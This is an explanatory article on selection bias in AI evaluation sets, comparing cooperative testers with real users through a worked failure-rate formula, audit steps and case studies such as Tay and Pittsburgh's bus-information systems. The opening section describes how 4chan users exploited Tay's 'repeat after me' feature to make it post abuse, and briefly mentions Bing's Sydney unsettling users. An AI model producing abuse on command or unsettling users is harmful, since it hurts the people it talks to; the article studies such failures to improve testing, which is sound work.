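# Selection bias from cooperative users in AI evaluation datasets

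## What an evaluation set is, and whose inputs it leaves out

Developers and researchers test AI systems by sending them inputs and counting how often the systems misbehave. Many of those inputs come from volunteers, paid crowdworkers or existing customers who agreed to help, or from a language model playing the part of a user. These sources produce fewer abusive, sloppy and strange messages than the public does, so a test built from their messages can give the wrong failure rate for the system in use. Statisticians call this error selection bias. It arises when an input's chance of being included in a test is related to whether the system misbehaves in response.

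An early and well-documented case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run "extensive user studies with diverse user groups" and stress-tested the chatbot, with the aim of making it pleasant to talk to. Microsoft also had some experience from XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which already had about 40 million users. A few hours after Tay's release, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) reports that they exploited Tay's "repeat after me" function, which made it parrot whatever a user typed. Tay also learned from its conversations,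 so some of the abuse came back later without prompting. It posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

The Tay case shows that a study can recruit people of every age and background and still recruit nobody who wants the product to fail. Sampling doesn't explain the whole failure, though. Microsoft had considered hostile users and prepared for "many types of abuses", but it overlooked this one. The design was also weak. Eric Horvitz, then a managing director of Microsoft's research arm, had staff look into the failure. *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2018) reports that they quickly found the design lacked basic good practice for chatbots, because nothing limited what Tay would absorb from its users. A careful engineer might have caught that by reading the list of features, without any test users.

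Tay also learned from its users, so even a perfectly representative test on the morning of release would have measured a system that had changed by the evening. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that developers of software that changes as it interacts with the public cannot be confident of how it will behave. The attack on Tay was also coordinated, and a single post changed the mix of messages within hours. The incident still shows that friendly test users can miss what unfriendly ones will find, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often that happens or how large the error usually is.

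### Evaluation set, target population, deployment traffic

An evaluation set is the collection of inputs on which someone tests an AI system. Deployment traffic consists of the inputs the system receives from its users. The target population is all the inputs, over a stated product and period, that the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about.

Suppose a bank wants to know how its help chatbot will behave next quarter. The target population is every message that anyone will send the chatbot in those three months. The evaluation set might be 2,000 questions that fifty employees wrote in a week. Last quarter's deployment traffic is a decent stand-in for the target population as long as the product and its users haven't changed much. The bank could also choose a narrower target, such as messages from logged-in customers about their own accounts, and then the evaluation set wouldn't need to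 include abuse from strangers. The bank therefore has to define its target population before it can tell whose messages the evaluation set leaves out.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat this as a matter of external validity: whether evidence from one setting carries over to the people, times and workflows in which a system will operate. In one of their examples, an employer mostly sees the job performance of people it hired, so a model that predicts well among past employees may predict poorly for applicants the employer used to reject. More accurate performance records would not help, because they would still leave out the rejected applicants. Likewise, grading the fifty employees' questions better would not help the bank learn how its chatbot handles other people's questions.

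NIST, the US standards agency, drew a related distinction in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because the test includes only some of the questions it could have included, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. If the test questions come from fifty polite employees, however, the universe of similar questions is also polite. The wider error bars account for chance in which of those questions were sampled, but not for the absence of other kinds of messages.

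Deployment traffic sometimes contains evidence that a lab lacks. In February 2023, Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, unsettled a New York Times reporter. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right about the lab, but Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had apparently unsettled a user in India months before.

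### Hostile, careless and bizarre inputs

Three kinds of input tend to go missing when the testers are cooperative. The bank's chatbot can supply an example of each.

- **Hostile input** aims to abuse the system or make it do what it should not. A man claims to be a bank employee running a security check and asks for the home address on his former wife's account.
- **Careless input** comes in good faith but is vague, incomplete, misspelt or mistaken. A customer types "card didnt work agian fix it" and names neither the card nor the shop.
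- **Bizarre input** falls outside what the designers expected. Someone pastes in a forwarded email chain, complete with a lasagne recipe and two legal disclaimers, and asks nothing.

These categories can be hard to tell apart because people sorting stored messages cannot see intent. An odd instruction in a pasted email, for example, may be an attack or an accident. Evaluators need a written rule for such cases and should expect two people applying it to disagree sometimes.

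Careless input is easy to overlook because it doesn't look alarming. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) identifies an unstated assumption in medical LLM testing that real users give the model full information in a single, clean prompt and then follow its instructions perfectly. Patients break this assumption when they mention a blood thinner only in the fourth message, or stop reading halfway through the answer. These patients mean no harm, and a benchmark made of tidy case descriptions leaves them out.

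Bizarre input is hard to collect for another reason. An evaluator can ask testers to be rude or write in a hurry, but cannot easily ask for a use nobody has thought of.

### Different people, or the same people behaving differently

Two causes keep such inputs out of an evaluation set. The first is selection among people, because those who take part differ from those who do not. A customer furious with the bank is unlikely to volunteer an afternoon to improve its chatbot. The second is changed behaviour, where the same person acts differently when paid or watched. The customer with the failed card was perhaps standing at a till. In a paid session at a desk, that customer would probably name the card and the shop and spell "again" correctly. Recruiting a hundred more such customers would not fix this, because they would tidy up their writing too.

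Orne (1962) gave the classic account of changed behaviour in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. He argued that people who agree to take part in a study usually want it to succeed and try to be a "good subject". They pick up cues about what the experimenter hopes to find from the recruitment notice, the room and even the order of the tasks, and they act to confirm it, largely without meaning to. Orne called these cues the experiment's demand characteristics.

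When an experimenter asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they asked "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in an experiment responded to the same request by asking "Where?" In another trial, the experimenter gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the subjects were still working and the experimenter gave up. In a later version, the experimenter told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They tended to continue for several hours, and afterwards explained that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar.

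Orne called this work highly informal, with three or four subjects in each group. A more careful experiment had similar results. Subjects in both groups spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room, without any sensory deprivation. One group had the trappings of a sensory-deprivation study, including a red panic button. The experimenters told the ten people in the other group that they were controls and gave them no button. Of 14 quantifiable measures, 13 differed in the direction Orne had predicted, six of them significantly at the 10% level.

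None of these people were testing chatbots, and a crowdworker paid by the task at home may care less about pleasing anyone than a student in a laboratory did. Still, the findings bear fairly directly on recruited testers, who use a system because they volunteered or were paid, not because they need it. A recruited tester may patiently rephrase a question for twenty minutes when a customer would have given up after two, and the conversation is then recorded as a success.

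Testers who want to help are not always polite to the chatbot. If they learn that the company wants it broken, they will attack it, perhaps far more inventively than any customer would. Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because subjects who notice what the experimenter wants may overcompensate in trying to be honest. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on what the testers believe the test is for. To find out what his subjects believed, Orne asked them afterwards, starting with an open question about the purpose of the study and not accepting "I don't know" as an answer.

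### How large the error is

The size of the error follows from three quantities for each group of inputs. Let W be the group's share of the target population, S its share of the evaluation set, and r its failure rate, meaning the share of its inputs on which the system misbehaves. Then, adding up over all the groups:

true failure rate = sum of W × r

rate the test reports, on average = sum of S × r

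bias = sum of (S − W) × r

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of the bank's traffic is ordinary, 4% is careless and 1% is hostile. The chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, 2% of careless ones and 10% of hostile ones. The employees' evaluation set is 99.8% ordinary and 0.2% careless, and has no hostile inputs.

| Kind of input | W | S | r | W × r | S × r | (S − W) × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
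| Ordinary | 95% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.0998% | +0.0048% |
| Careless | 4% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.080% | 0.0040% | −0.0760% |
| Hostile | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0.100% | 0% | −0.1000% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 0.275% | 0.1038% | −0.1712% |

The test gives a failure rate of about 0.104%, but the true rate is 0.275%, 2.6 times as high. Over a million messages, the bank would expect about 1,040 failures and get 2,750. Careless and hostile messages make up 5% of the traffic but cause 1,800 of those failures, nearly two thirds.

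A bigger test does not reduce the bias, because the formula for the bias does not include the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs drawn in the same proportions, the bank would typically get a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%, which is precise but estimates the wrong quantity.

The bank also can't work out the bias from the test result alone. If the chatbot failed on every hostile message instead of a tenth of them, the true rate would rise to 1.175%, but the test result would still be 0.104%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general argument that a test with no harmful outputs limits the harm rate only on the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Without a further assumption linking that distribution to deployment, the test places no upper limit on the harm rate in use, because all the harm could come from kinds of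 input that the test almost never samples and the public sends constantly. Weighting the results can correct for a group that the test includes too rarely, but not for a group that it leaves out entirely, because there are no results to weight.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. A second chatbot might fail on 0.05% of ordinary messages, 2% of careless ones and 30% of hostile ones. It would then fail on about 0.054% of the employees' evaluation set, roughly half the first chatbot's rate, but on about 0.43% of real traffic, 1.5 times the first's rate.

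The bias vanishes when the failure rate r is the same for every group. Any mix of testers then gives the right answer, because W and S each add up to 100%. For example, cooperative volunteers are as good as the public for measuring a fault that strikes messages at random. The bias affects only failures that depend on what people send, but these include most of the failures that evaluators worry about.

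Over-representing hostile inputs has the opposite effect, making the failure rate look too high. An evaluation set that is 80% ordinary, 10% careless and 10% hostile would give a failure rate of 1.28% for the bank's first chatbot, between four and five times the true rate. Many safety benchmarks over-represent hostile inputs on purpose because they are stress tests, which use inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failure. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public chat log. The benchmark prompts had average similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. The log mostly reflects ordinary use, as Kaur points out, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But treating a failure rate measured on them as an estimate of the rate in everyday traffic would make most systems look much worse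 than they are.

The formula assumes that careless messages fail as often in the test as in real use. Changed behaviour can break that assumption too. If r′ is a group's failure rate in the test, the bias gains a second term, the sum of S × (r′ − r). An employee who has to write a careless message may drop a letter or two but still mention the card, the shop and the date, which the chatbot may handle quite well. Raising careless inputs to their proper 4% of the evaluation set would then correct the shares but leave part of the error.

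## Checking who supplied the inputs and what was filtered out

The bank knew that fifty employees had written its evaluation set, so it could guess whose messages were missing. An evaluator who receives a finished file of prompts usually knows much less. To find out whose messages are missing, the evaluator can trace an imaginary message from the public to the final file and ask at each step who or what drops out. Good examples to trace are messages from the customer with the failed card and the man who wants his former wife's address.

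### Six steps from the public to the file

1. **Invitation.** Who heard about the study, and who was allowed to join? An email to newsletter subscribers misses everyone who has unsubscribed.
2. **Consent.** Who refused, or agreed and later withdrew? People doing something embarrassing or illegal have the best reasons to refuse.
3. **Instructions.** What did the organisers ask for? "Write a clear question about your account" rules out unclear questions and questions about anything else.
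4. **Payment.** What did contributors earn money for, and what could cost them that money?
5. **Quality checks.** Which contributors did the organisers reject, and on what grounds?
6. **Cleaning.** Which inputs did someone delete or rewrite afterwards? Correcting the spelling removes careless inputs, and a minimum length removes empty messages.

For each step, the auditor should record how many people or inputs went in, how many came out and which rule removed the rest. The auditor then has to judge whether the system would have failed more often on what was removed. If the organisers still have the discarded inputs, the auditor can check this by running the system on a few hundred of them and comparing the failure rates.

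Studies often lose the most participants before any quality check. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about crowdworkers who use language models. Of the 401 people who opened the survey, 162 finished it, and the team then removed seven responses. A report that mentioned only those seven would leave out the 239 people who didn't finish.

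Some exclusion counts also miss filtering that happened before the study began. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) began with 424 paid participants and excluded four for failing attention checks, a loss of under 1%. But the researchers had recruited from a pre-qualified pool of people experienced in testing AI models and required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier work. They also disabled copying and pasting. These choices suited their goal of measuring how well capable people do. But if an evaluator asked the same 420 people to write messages for the bank's chatbot, the messages would come from people more competent than typical customers.

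### Volunteers

Volunteers select themselves by interest and goodwill, so most of the filtering happens when people decide whether to take part. Organisers can invite volunteers to attack a system, but this attracts people who enjoy doing so.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a pilot in which 88 student volunteers filled in a survey in person, some with a language model's help. Some behaviour that was frequent among paid online participants, such as browsing other websites halfway through, did not occur among the volunteers. The pilot cannot separate the effect of volunteering from the effect of in-person supervision, but a lab session with volunteers involves both.

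A second request for consent loses more people. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, started with 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study. When the team later asked these people for their work records from a survey platform, 425 agreed. Those who declined had used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed, which is somewhat reassuring. Any evaluator can compare the groups this way, but only on traits known for both.

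Other volunteers take part in exchange for a benefit. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, gives visitors free access to them. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Because people bring their own questions, the inputs are probably closer to real use than prompts written for a test. But free access appeals most to people who already like using chatbots. WildChat, a public chat log, also seems to have drawn heavy users by offering free access in exchange for data.

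### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The organiser approves or rejects each piece of work, and a worker's approval rate is the share approved. Many studies admit only workers whose rate is above a threshold. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of phishing emails, required a 95% approval rate and at least 50 earlier submissions, while Xu and Malkin required a rate above 98%.

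It is unclear how many people these thresholds exclude. Sehgal and colleagues collected records from 408 Prolific workers and found that organisers had approved about 99.7% of submissions, so the typical worker would easily clear a 95% threshold. However, people with many rejections may have left the platform before anyone could study them. The threat of rejection probably also changes how the remaining workers behave, since a careless-looking message could lose them future work. Even when the same team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without any approval requirement, novices with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in all three countries the survey covered.

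Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, placed in a task to catch people who aren't reading. Removing these people also removes their careless inputs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes a study in which people rated chatbot replies. Attention checks, minimum times and later quality checks removed about 25% of the recruits, even though every recruit had an approval rate above 95%.

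In a hypothetical example, 1,000 recruits each write one message to the bank's chatbot. The checks remove 250 recruits, 10% of whom wrote careless messages. Of the 750 who remain, 2% wrote careless messages. The checks therefore reduce the share of careless messages from 4%, which matches the bank's real traffic, to 2%.

Attention checks are also crude. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) re-examines an experiment that gave each person four checks and finds only modest correlations between the results. Inattentive people can pass by luck and attentive people can misread a question, so the resulting bias can go in either direction. *URL Inspection Tasks* used no attention checks, partly because they can make people more attentive than usual.

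Crowdworkers write carelessly, but their messages are a poor substitute for those of hurried customers. MTurk pays by the task, not by the hour, and *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) points out that this rewards speed over thoroughness. A hurried worker has no failed card to describe and types the least that will be accepted.

### Text pasted from language models

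Some crowdworkers now let a language model write for them. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk and recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged participants as suspected model users if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, although both groups had approval rates above 98%. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used a model.

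Sehgal and colleagues found a much lower rate than Xu and Malkin's 8%. They compared the 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, though 68% of the workers had done so at least once. The 1% figure covers all kinds of study and leaves out other chatbots, which most of the workers also used. Xu and Malkin's 8% came from four people out of 50, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. Writing test messages invites pasting, so an evaluator should probably expect more than 1%.

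Payment does little to deter AI assistance. Organisers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision in studies whose instructions were known to forbid AI. However, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so capping the number of inputs from each person would limit the damage. Inputs should also carry a contributor code so that an auditor can review each person's work together.

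Pasted text tends to be long, polished and repetitive. In one open question that Xu and Malkin analysed, suspected model-written answers had a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and were more alike. The platform may explain some of the difference, since 41 of the 46 suspected respondents came from MTurk. Speed is a less reliable sign. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen model-written answers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a clue. But Xu and Malkin's suspected respondents took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

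Blocking the paste function has a drawback. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

More than half of those 44 researchers had thrown away the suspect data, while 27% had kept it with a label. Labelling is better for an evaluation set, because real customers also paste in text that a language model wrote. Such text belongs in the set at roughly the rate customers send it.

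### Existing customers

The great advantage of messages from existing customers is that someone needed an answer, but several groups drop out before the messages reach an evaluator. The sample of about 1.1 million conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excludes users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and business plans. Some business contracts also bar a provider from keeping messages, so evaluators cannot recover them later by choosing a different sample.

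These rules suited a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but they would be a poor basis for a safety test. Banned users probably sent many of the hostile inputs, and they can come back with a new account. People may delete a conversation because it went badly or was about something private.

Usage data can also miss people who have stopped using a product. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The older accounts had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 with further controls. The company says the difference could reflect learning, but it could also reflect survivorship bias, because the company could not observe people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped using Claude.

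*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that some customers who stay have learned to word their requests better, but that this explains little of how they differ from other customers. The study followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large, and the future heavy users had stood out from their earliest conversations. The measure of completed tasks was rough, because human judges often disagreed with one another and with the model that applied it. Many conversations that the model marked incomplete had no definite task, such as one in which the user only wrote "Hi", so an evaluator looking for vague inputs may find some among them.

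*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which covers about 140,000 conversations from some 8,000 users, also found that people settled into certain ways of phrasing requests. They began experimenting again when the chatbot moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Logs from a settled period may therefore contain fewer odd inputs than a new model will receive in its first weeks.

The bank can reduce these losses by sampling from all the messages it received last quarter, instead of starting from its current list of customers. The sample would then include messages from accounts closed since, as far as the law and the customers' choices allow. The bank should also record how long each sender had been a customer and report the failure rate for new customers separately. To estimate the share of messages that go wrong, it should sample messages rather than customers, because picking one message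 from each customer would give someone who wrote once the same weight as someone who wrote every day.

### Hostile contributors: separate filters for inputs and labels

Many datasets contain both inputs and labels, which are judgements about the inputs, such as whether a message is safe or which of two replies is better. A hostile contributor's labels may be worthless, but cleaning usually deletes their inputs too, and those are the inputs the test lacks.

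Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to tell helpful contributors from what they called trolls. They started with 30,000 messages written by crowdworkers, which already had reliable safety labels. They drew small samples from these, assigned about ten messages to each invented user, and corrupted the labels of half of the users in various ways. They then trained a classifier on 200 of these messages to tell safe from unsafe, and measured its error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. When every user was a helper, the error rate was 4%.

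| Type of troll | Messages sent | Labels given | Error, nothing removed | Error, after filter | Error, perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | Mostly reversed | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Hard to judge | Mostly reversed | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Often random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" | 22% | 10% | 5% |
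| Gaslight | Hard and unsafe | Always "safe" | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter in the table was the best overall of the six methods tested. It trains several classifiers, each on part of the data, and has each one predict the labels of messages it has not seen. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the filter drops everything from that user. It then drops individual messages from the remaining users wherever the label and prediction disagree. Considering all of a user's messages together helps because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly.

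Against gaslight trolls, none of the methods did better than doing nothing, and this filter did worse. It also discarded a lot of good data, since only 54% of the messages it removed in the test with standard trolls had wrong labels. The percentages come from a small artificial dataset in which half the users were trolls, so they don't measure how much damage trolls do elsewhere.

Dropping doubtful messages is often reasonable when training a classifier, but not when building an evaluation set. Master and gaslight trolls send only difficult messages, and the filter deletes those messages because of their labels. An evaluator can instead keep the messages and have an independent grader relabel them.

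Ju and colleagues also studied real conversations between the public and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor because they were off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. They rated 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, as rude or inappropriate. Filtering this log for quality would remove nearly a third of it, including most of the hostile, careless and bizarre messages. A troll detector could instead be used to find messages that the evaluation set should include.

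Bad labels can distort a ranking even when every input is genuine. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) treated the ranking from 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models as correct, then replaced some of the votes with random ones to simulate careless voters. Of three models they tracked, 10% random votes moved one up from 39th place to 34th, moved another down from 36th to 41st, and left the third at 21st. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, which made their ranks easier to disturb. Votes cast deliberately for a chosen model could have a larger effect. When these made up 10% of votes, the model in 36th place rose to 29th.

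The random-vote experiment left the prompts unchanged. A visitor may ask Chatbot Arena a real question, read one of the answers and then vote arbitrarily to move on. That vote is noise, but the question is as good as any other. Careless votes are also hard to identify. When Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, the students agreed very little, so an odd vote may be an honest one. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, and asking voters for written reasons.

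*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists Chatbot Arena's safeguards, which include detecting malicious users, blocking bots and removing duplicate prompts. Anyone building an evaluation set from such a site should check whether the prompts of excluded voters were removed too. Removing duplicates also changes the relative frequency of prompts. If thousands of people open with the same two-word greeting, an evaluator can store it once but should record how many times it was sent.

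Inputs and labels therefore need separate filters. The evaluator should keep any input that belongs to the target population, however rude or garbled, and any label that independent graders mostly agree with. If the target population is human use, the evaluator should remove prompts from an automated vote-rigging script but keep abuse from a real customer, even if that customer's ratings are unreliable. The evaluator should record the two decisions in separate columns, with reasons, so that someone else can reverse them. Some inputs must still be removed for legal or privacy reasons, and the evaluator should at least count those by type.

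### A benchmark of commissioned prompts

Some evaluation sets contain no prompts from the public. For its safety benchmark AILuminate, MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI systems, paid three suppliers to produce 24,000 prompts across 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Half of the prompts are for practice and half for official grading. The suppliers had to write as two imaginary users, each either malicious or vulnerable. The "naive" user asks for harmful material directly, and the "knowledgeable" user tries a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

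The six-step audit shows that nearly all the selection came from the instructions and the payment. Cooperative contractors imagined what uncooperative people would write. Fifteen volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, and MLCommons compared the lengths of its prompts with those of prompts in a log of real users. It required suppliers to declare when a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, but it did not require people to write everything themselves.

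Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that neither imaginary user is an expert attacker who adapts to the system's replies, and they say such an attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. They also acknowledge that they used no recorded prompts from real users, which they considered almost impossible to obtain given privacy rules and the nature of the material, and that each test is a single prompt and reply.

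An appendix lists ways the benchmark could mislead, possible safeguards, and whether MLCommons adopted them. One risk is that the benchmark does not capture how the task varies in the real world. MLCommons adopted none of the three safeguards listed for it: taking prompts from deployed systems, collecting more from the wider community, or recording real users under realistic laboratory conditions. It also did not adopt the safeguard of statistically comparing the test prompts with prompts from a system in use and publishing the differences. Another listed risk is that the prompts focus on adversarial users, and MLCommons did not adopt the safeguard of making that focus clear.

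The benchmark can still compare systems on the same set of dangerous requests, and its grades are mostly comparisons of this kind. But it has the same number of prompts for every hazard, regardless of how often each one comes up in deployment, so the percentage of unsafe responses doesn't measure how often any real product fails.

Auditors can use the same sort of checklist on other benchmarks. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, expanded it to 57 possible problems and 196 safeguards and applied it to 26 benchmarks. All 26 had significant risks in at least one of five areas, such as how completely they covered their subject. The scoring takes judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 safeguards. At least two people should therefore do an audit and compare notes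 before any of them sees the test results.

### Signs to look for in the data

| Source | What it tends to filter out | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | People who are uninterested, annoyed or short of time | Long, patient conversations; few abandoned ones |
| Crowdworkers | Careless writers and people with rejected work | Complete sentences; hardly any empty or off-topic messages |
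| Crowdworkers who paste model-written text | Ordinary human phrasing and mistakes | Long, polished inputs that resemble one another, often from a few contributors |
| Existing customers | People who left, were banned, opted out or have contracts barring storage | Few new accounts; no closed or banned ones |
| Commissioned writers | Expert attackers and uses that nobody planned for | Equal numbers per category; repeated templates |
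| Any source after cleaning by label quality | Hostile inputs, along with their bad labels | Whole contributors missing; no record of what was deleted |

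## Measuring how far testers differ from real users

An audit shows whose messages are probably missing from an evaluation set, but not how much their absence changes the result. To measure that, an evaluator needs to compare results across different users or wordings while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

An evaluator can have recruited testers and members of the public use the same version of a product, then compare how well each group does. This measures the combined effect of all the differences between the groups, including what they ask for, how they ask and when they give up, but it can't show which of these mattered. Alternatively, the evaluator can send the system a tidy request and a realistic request for the same task and check both answers in the same way. This isolates the effect of wording, but leaves open whether testers bring the same tasks as the public.

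Comparing a published benchmark score with a product's success rate in use doesn't show how far testers differ from real users. The tasks, users, wording and usually the definition of success all differ, so the gap could come from any of them.

### Recruited and public callers on one bus line

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Let's Go, a telephone system that recognised speech and gave out Pittsburgh bus times. It answered the transit authority's customer line on nights and weekends, when no staff were on duty. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) used it to find out whether laboratory callers behave like the public.

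Ai and colleagues first read 15 earlier studies to see how researchers usually ran such tests. Most had recruited students or colleagues, and nearly all had set fixed tasks. Only one had found likely users through a market research company. Ai and colleagues then followed the usual practice, recruiting 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh. The subjects practised for two minutes, then phoned Let's Go from a landline in the laboratory to complete three tasks, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 pm. The researchers presented the tasks as maps and pictures so that the subjects would choose their own words. After excluding calls in which a subject did more than one task, they compared the remaining 102 calls with 200 that the public had made on two weekdays and two weekend days. Both groups used the same version of the system.

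The estimated completion rate was 80.7% for the recruited subjects and 67% for the public, so public calls failed about 1.7 times as often. Treating every call as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 points for the difference, but the real uncertainty is larger because most subjects made several calls. The rates are also automatic estimates, which count a call as complete if the system gathered enough information to search its database and then gave the caller a result, even if it had misheard the stop.

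The subjects stayed on the line longer than public callers, said more in each turn and spoke faster. Public callers interrupted more, pressed more telephone keys and asked for help more often. Background noise was the only sound in 20% of the public's opening turns, compared with 2% of the subjects'. Most public callers opened with a route number, because they already knew their bus and wanted the time. Subjects often opened with a place, probably because their tasks consisted of places and times. These differences affect design as well as scores, since public callers who want help but keep interrupting need a short help message, while a longer one would have been adequate in the laboratory.

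Ai and colleagues concluded that the conversations were similar in structure, which was partly true. Subjects and real users did not differ significantly in how often they supplied information, or in how often the system asked them for it or confirmed it. But the subjects gave more yes-or-no answers and said fewer things that the system could not classify. Software labelled the turns from the speech recogniser's output, which may have been less accurate on noisy calls.

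The researchers also compared the public's weekday and weekend calls and found no significant differences on any measure. This check is worth copying in other evaluations because it shows how much two samples of real use differ from each other.

The study can't separate the effect of who the callers were from the effect of their surroundings. The recruited subjects sat in a quiet room, while many members of the public may have been standing in the street, worried about missing a bus. A third group, made up of recruited people phoning from bus stops on their own mobiles, would have helped to separate the two effects.

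### A system that won the test and lost with the public

A few years later, four teams each provided a system for the same bus line. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* how the systems did, first in a controlled test and then with the public. The callers in the controlled test were mostly speech researchers from around the world, few of whom knew Pittsburgh. They followed illustrated scenarios and called each system twice. One system, which a graduate student had built for a class, had connection problems and completed fewer tasks, so the organisers left it out of the live test. The other three took turns answering the public in two-day blocks in July and August 2010. Each had 14 days, with an equal share of weekdays and weekends.

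People checked by hand whether each caller had received a correct answer. The table gives the completion rates, with standard errors in brackets.

| System | Researchers | Public | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | −4.6 points |
| 3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | −24.8 points |
| 4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | −2.7 points |

The rates for Systems 1, 3 and 4 all fell, but only System 3's fall is too large to be chance. An evaluator therefore can't just subtract the average fall of about 11 points from the next system's test score.

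The best system also differed between the two groups. System 3 led System 4 by 14.8 points among researchers but trailed it by 7.3 points among the public, a shift of 22.1 points. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for this shift is roughly 9 to 35 points. The interval doesn't account for repeat callers, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

Speech recognition seems to explain much of the change. In the controlled test, Systems 3 and 4 had almost the same word error rate, 27.9% and 27.5%. With the public, the rates rose to 42.5% and 35.7%, and for every system a higher error rate went with lower completion. System 3 was the least likely to confirm what it had heard, and its calls were the shortest. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time. Black and colleagues think these narrow questions probably made the public's answers easier to recognise,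 whereas the researchers' way of speaking may have depended less on the question.

One kind of failure barely showed up in the controlled test. In 11 of the researchers' 75 calls, System 3 said that it did not cover the requested bus or that no bus was running at that time, and it was right every time. It gave one of these answers in 30% of public calls, and about 60% of those answers were wrong.

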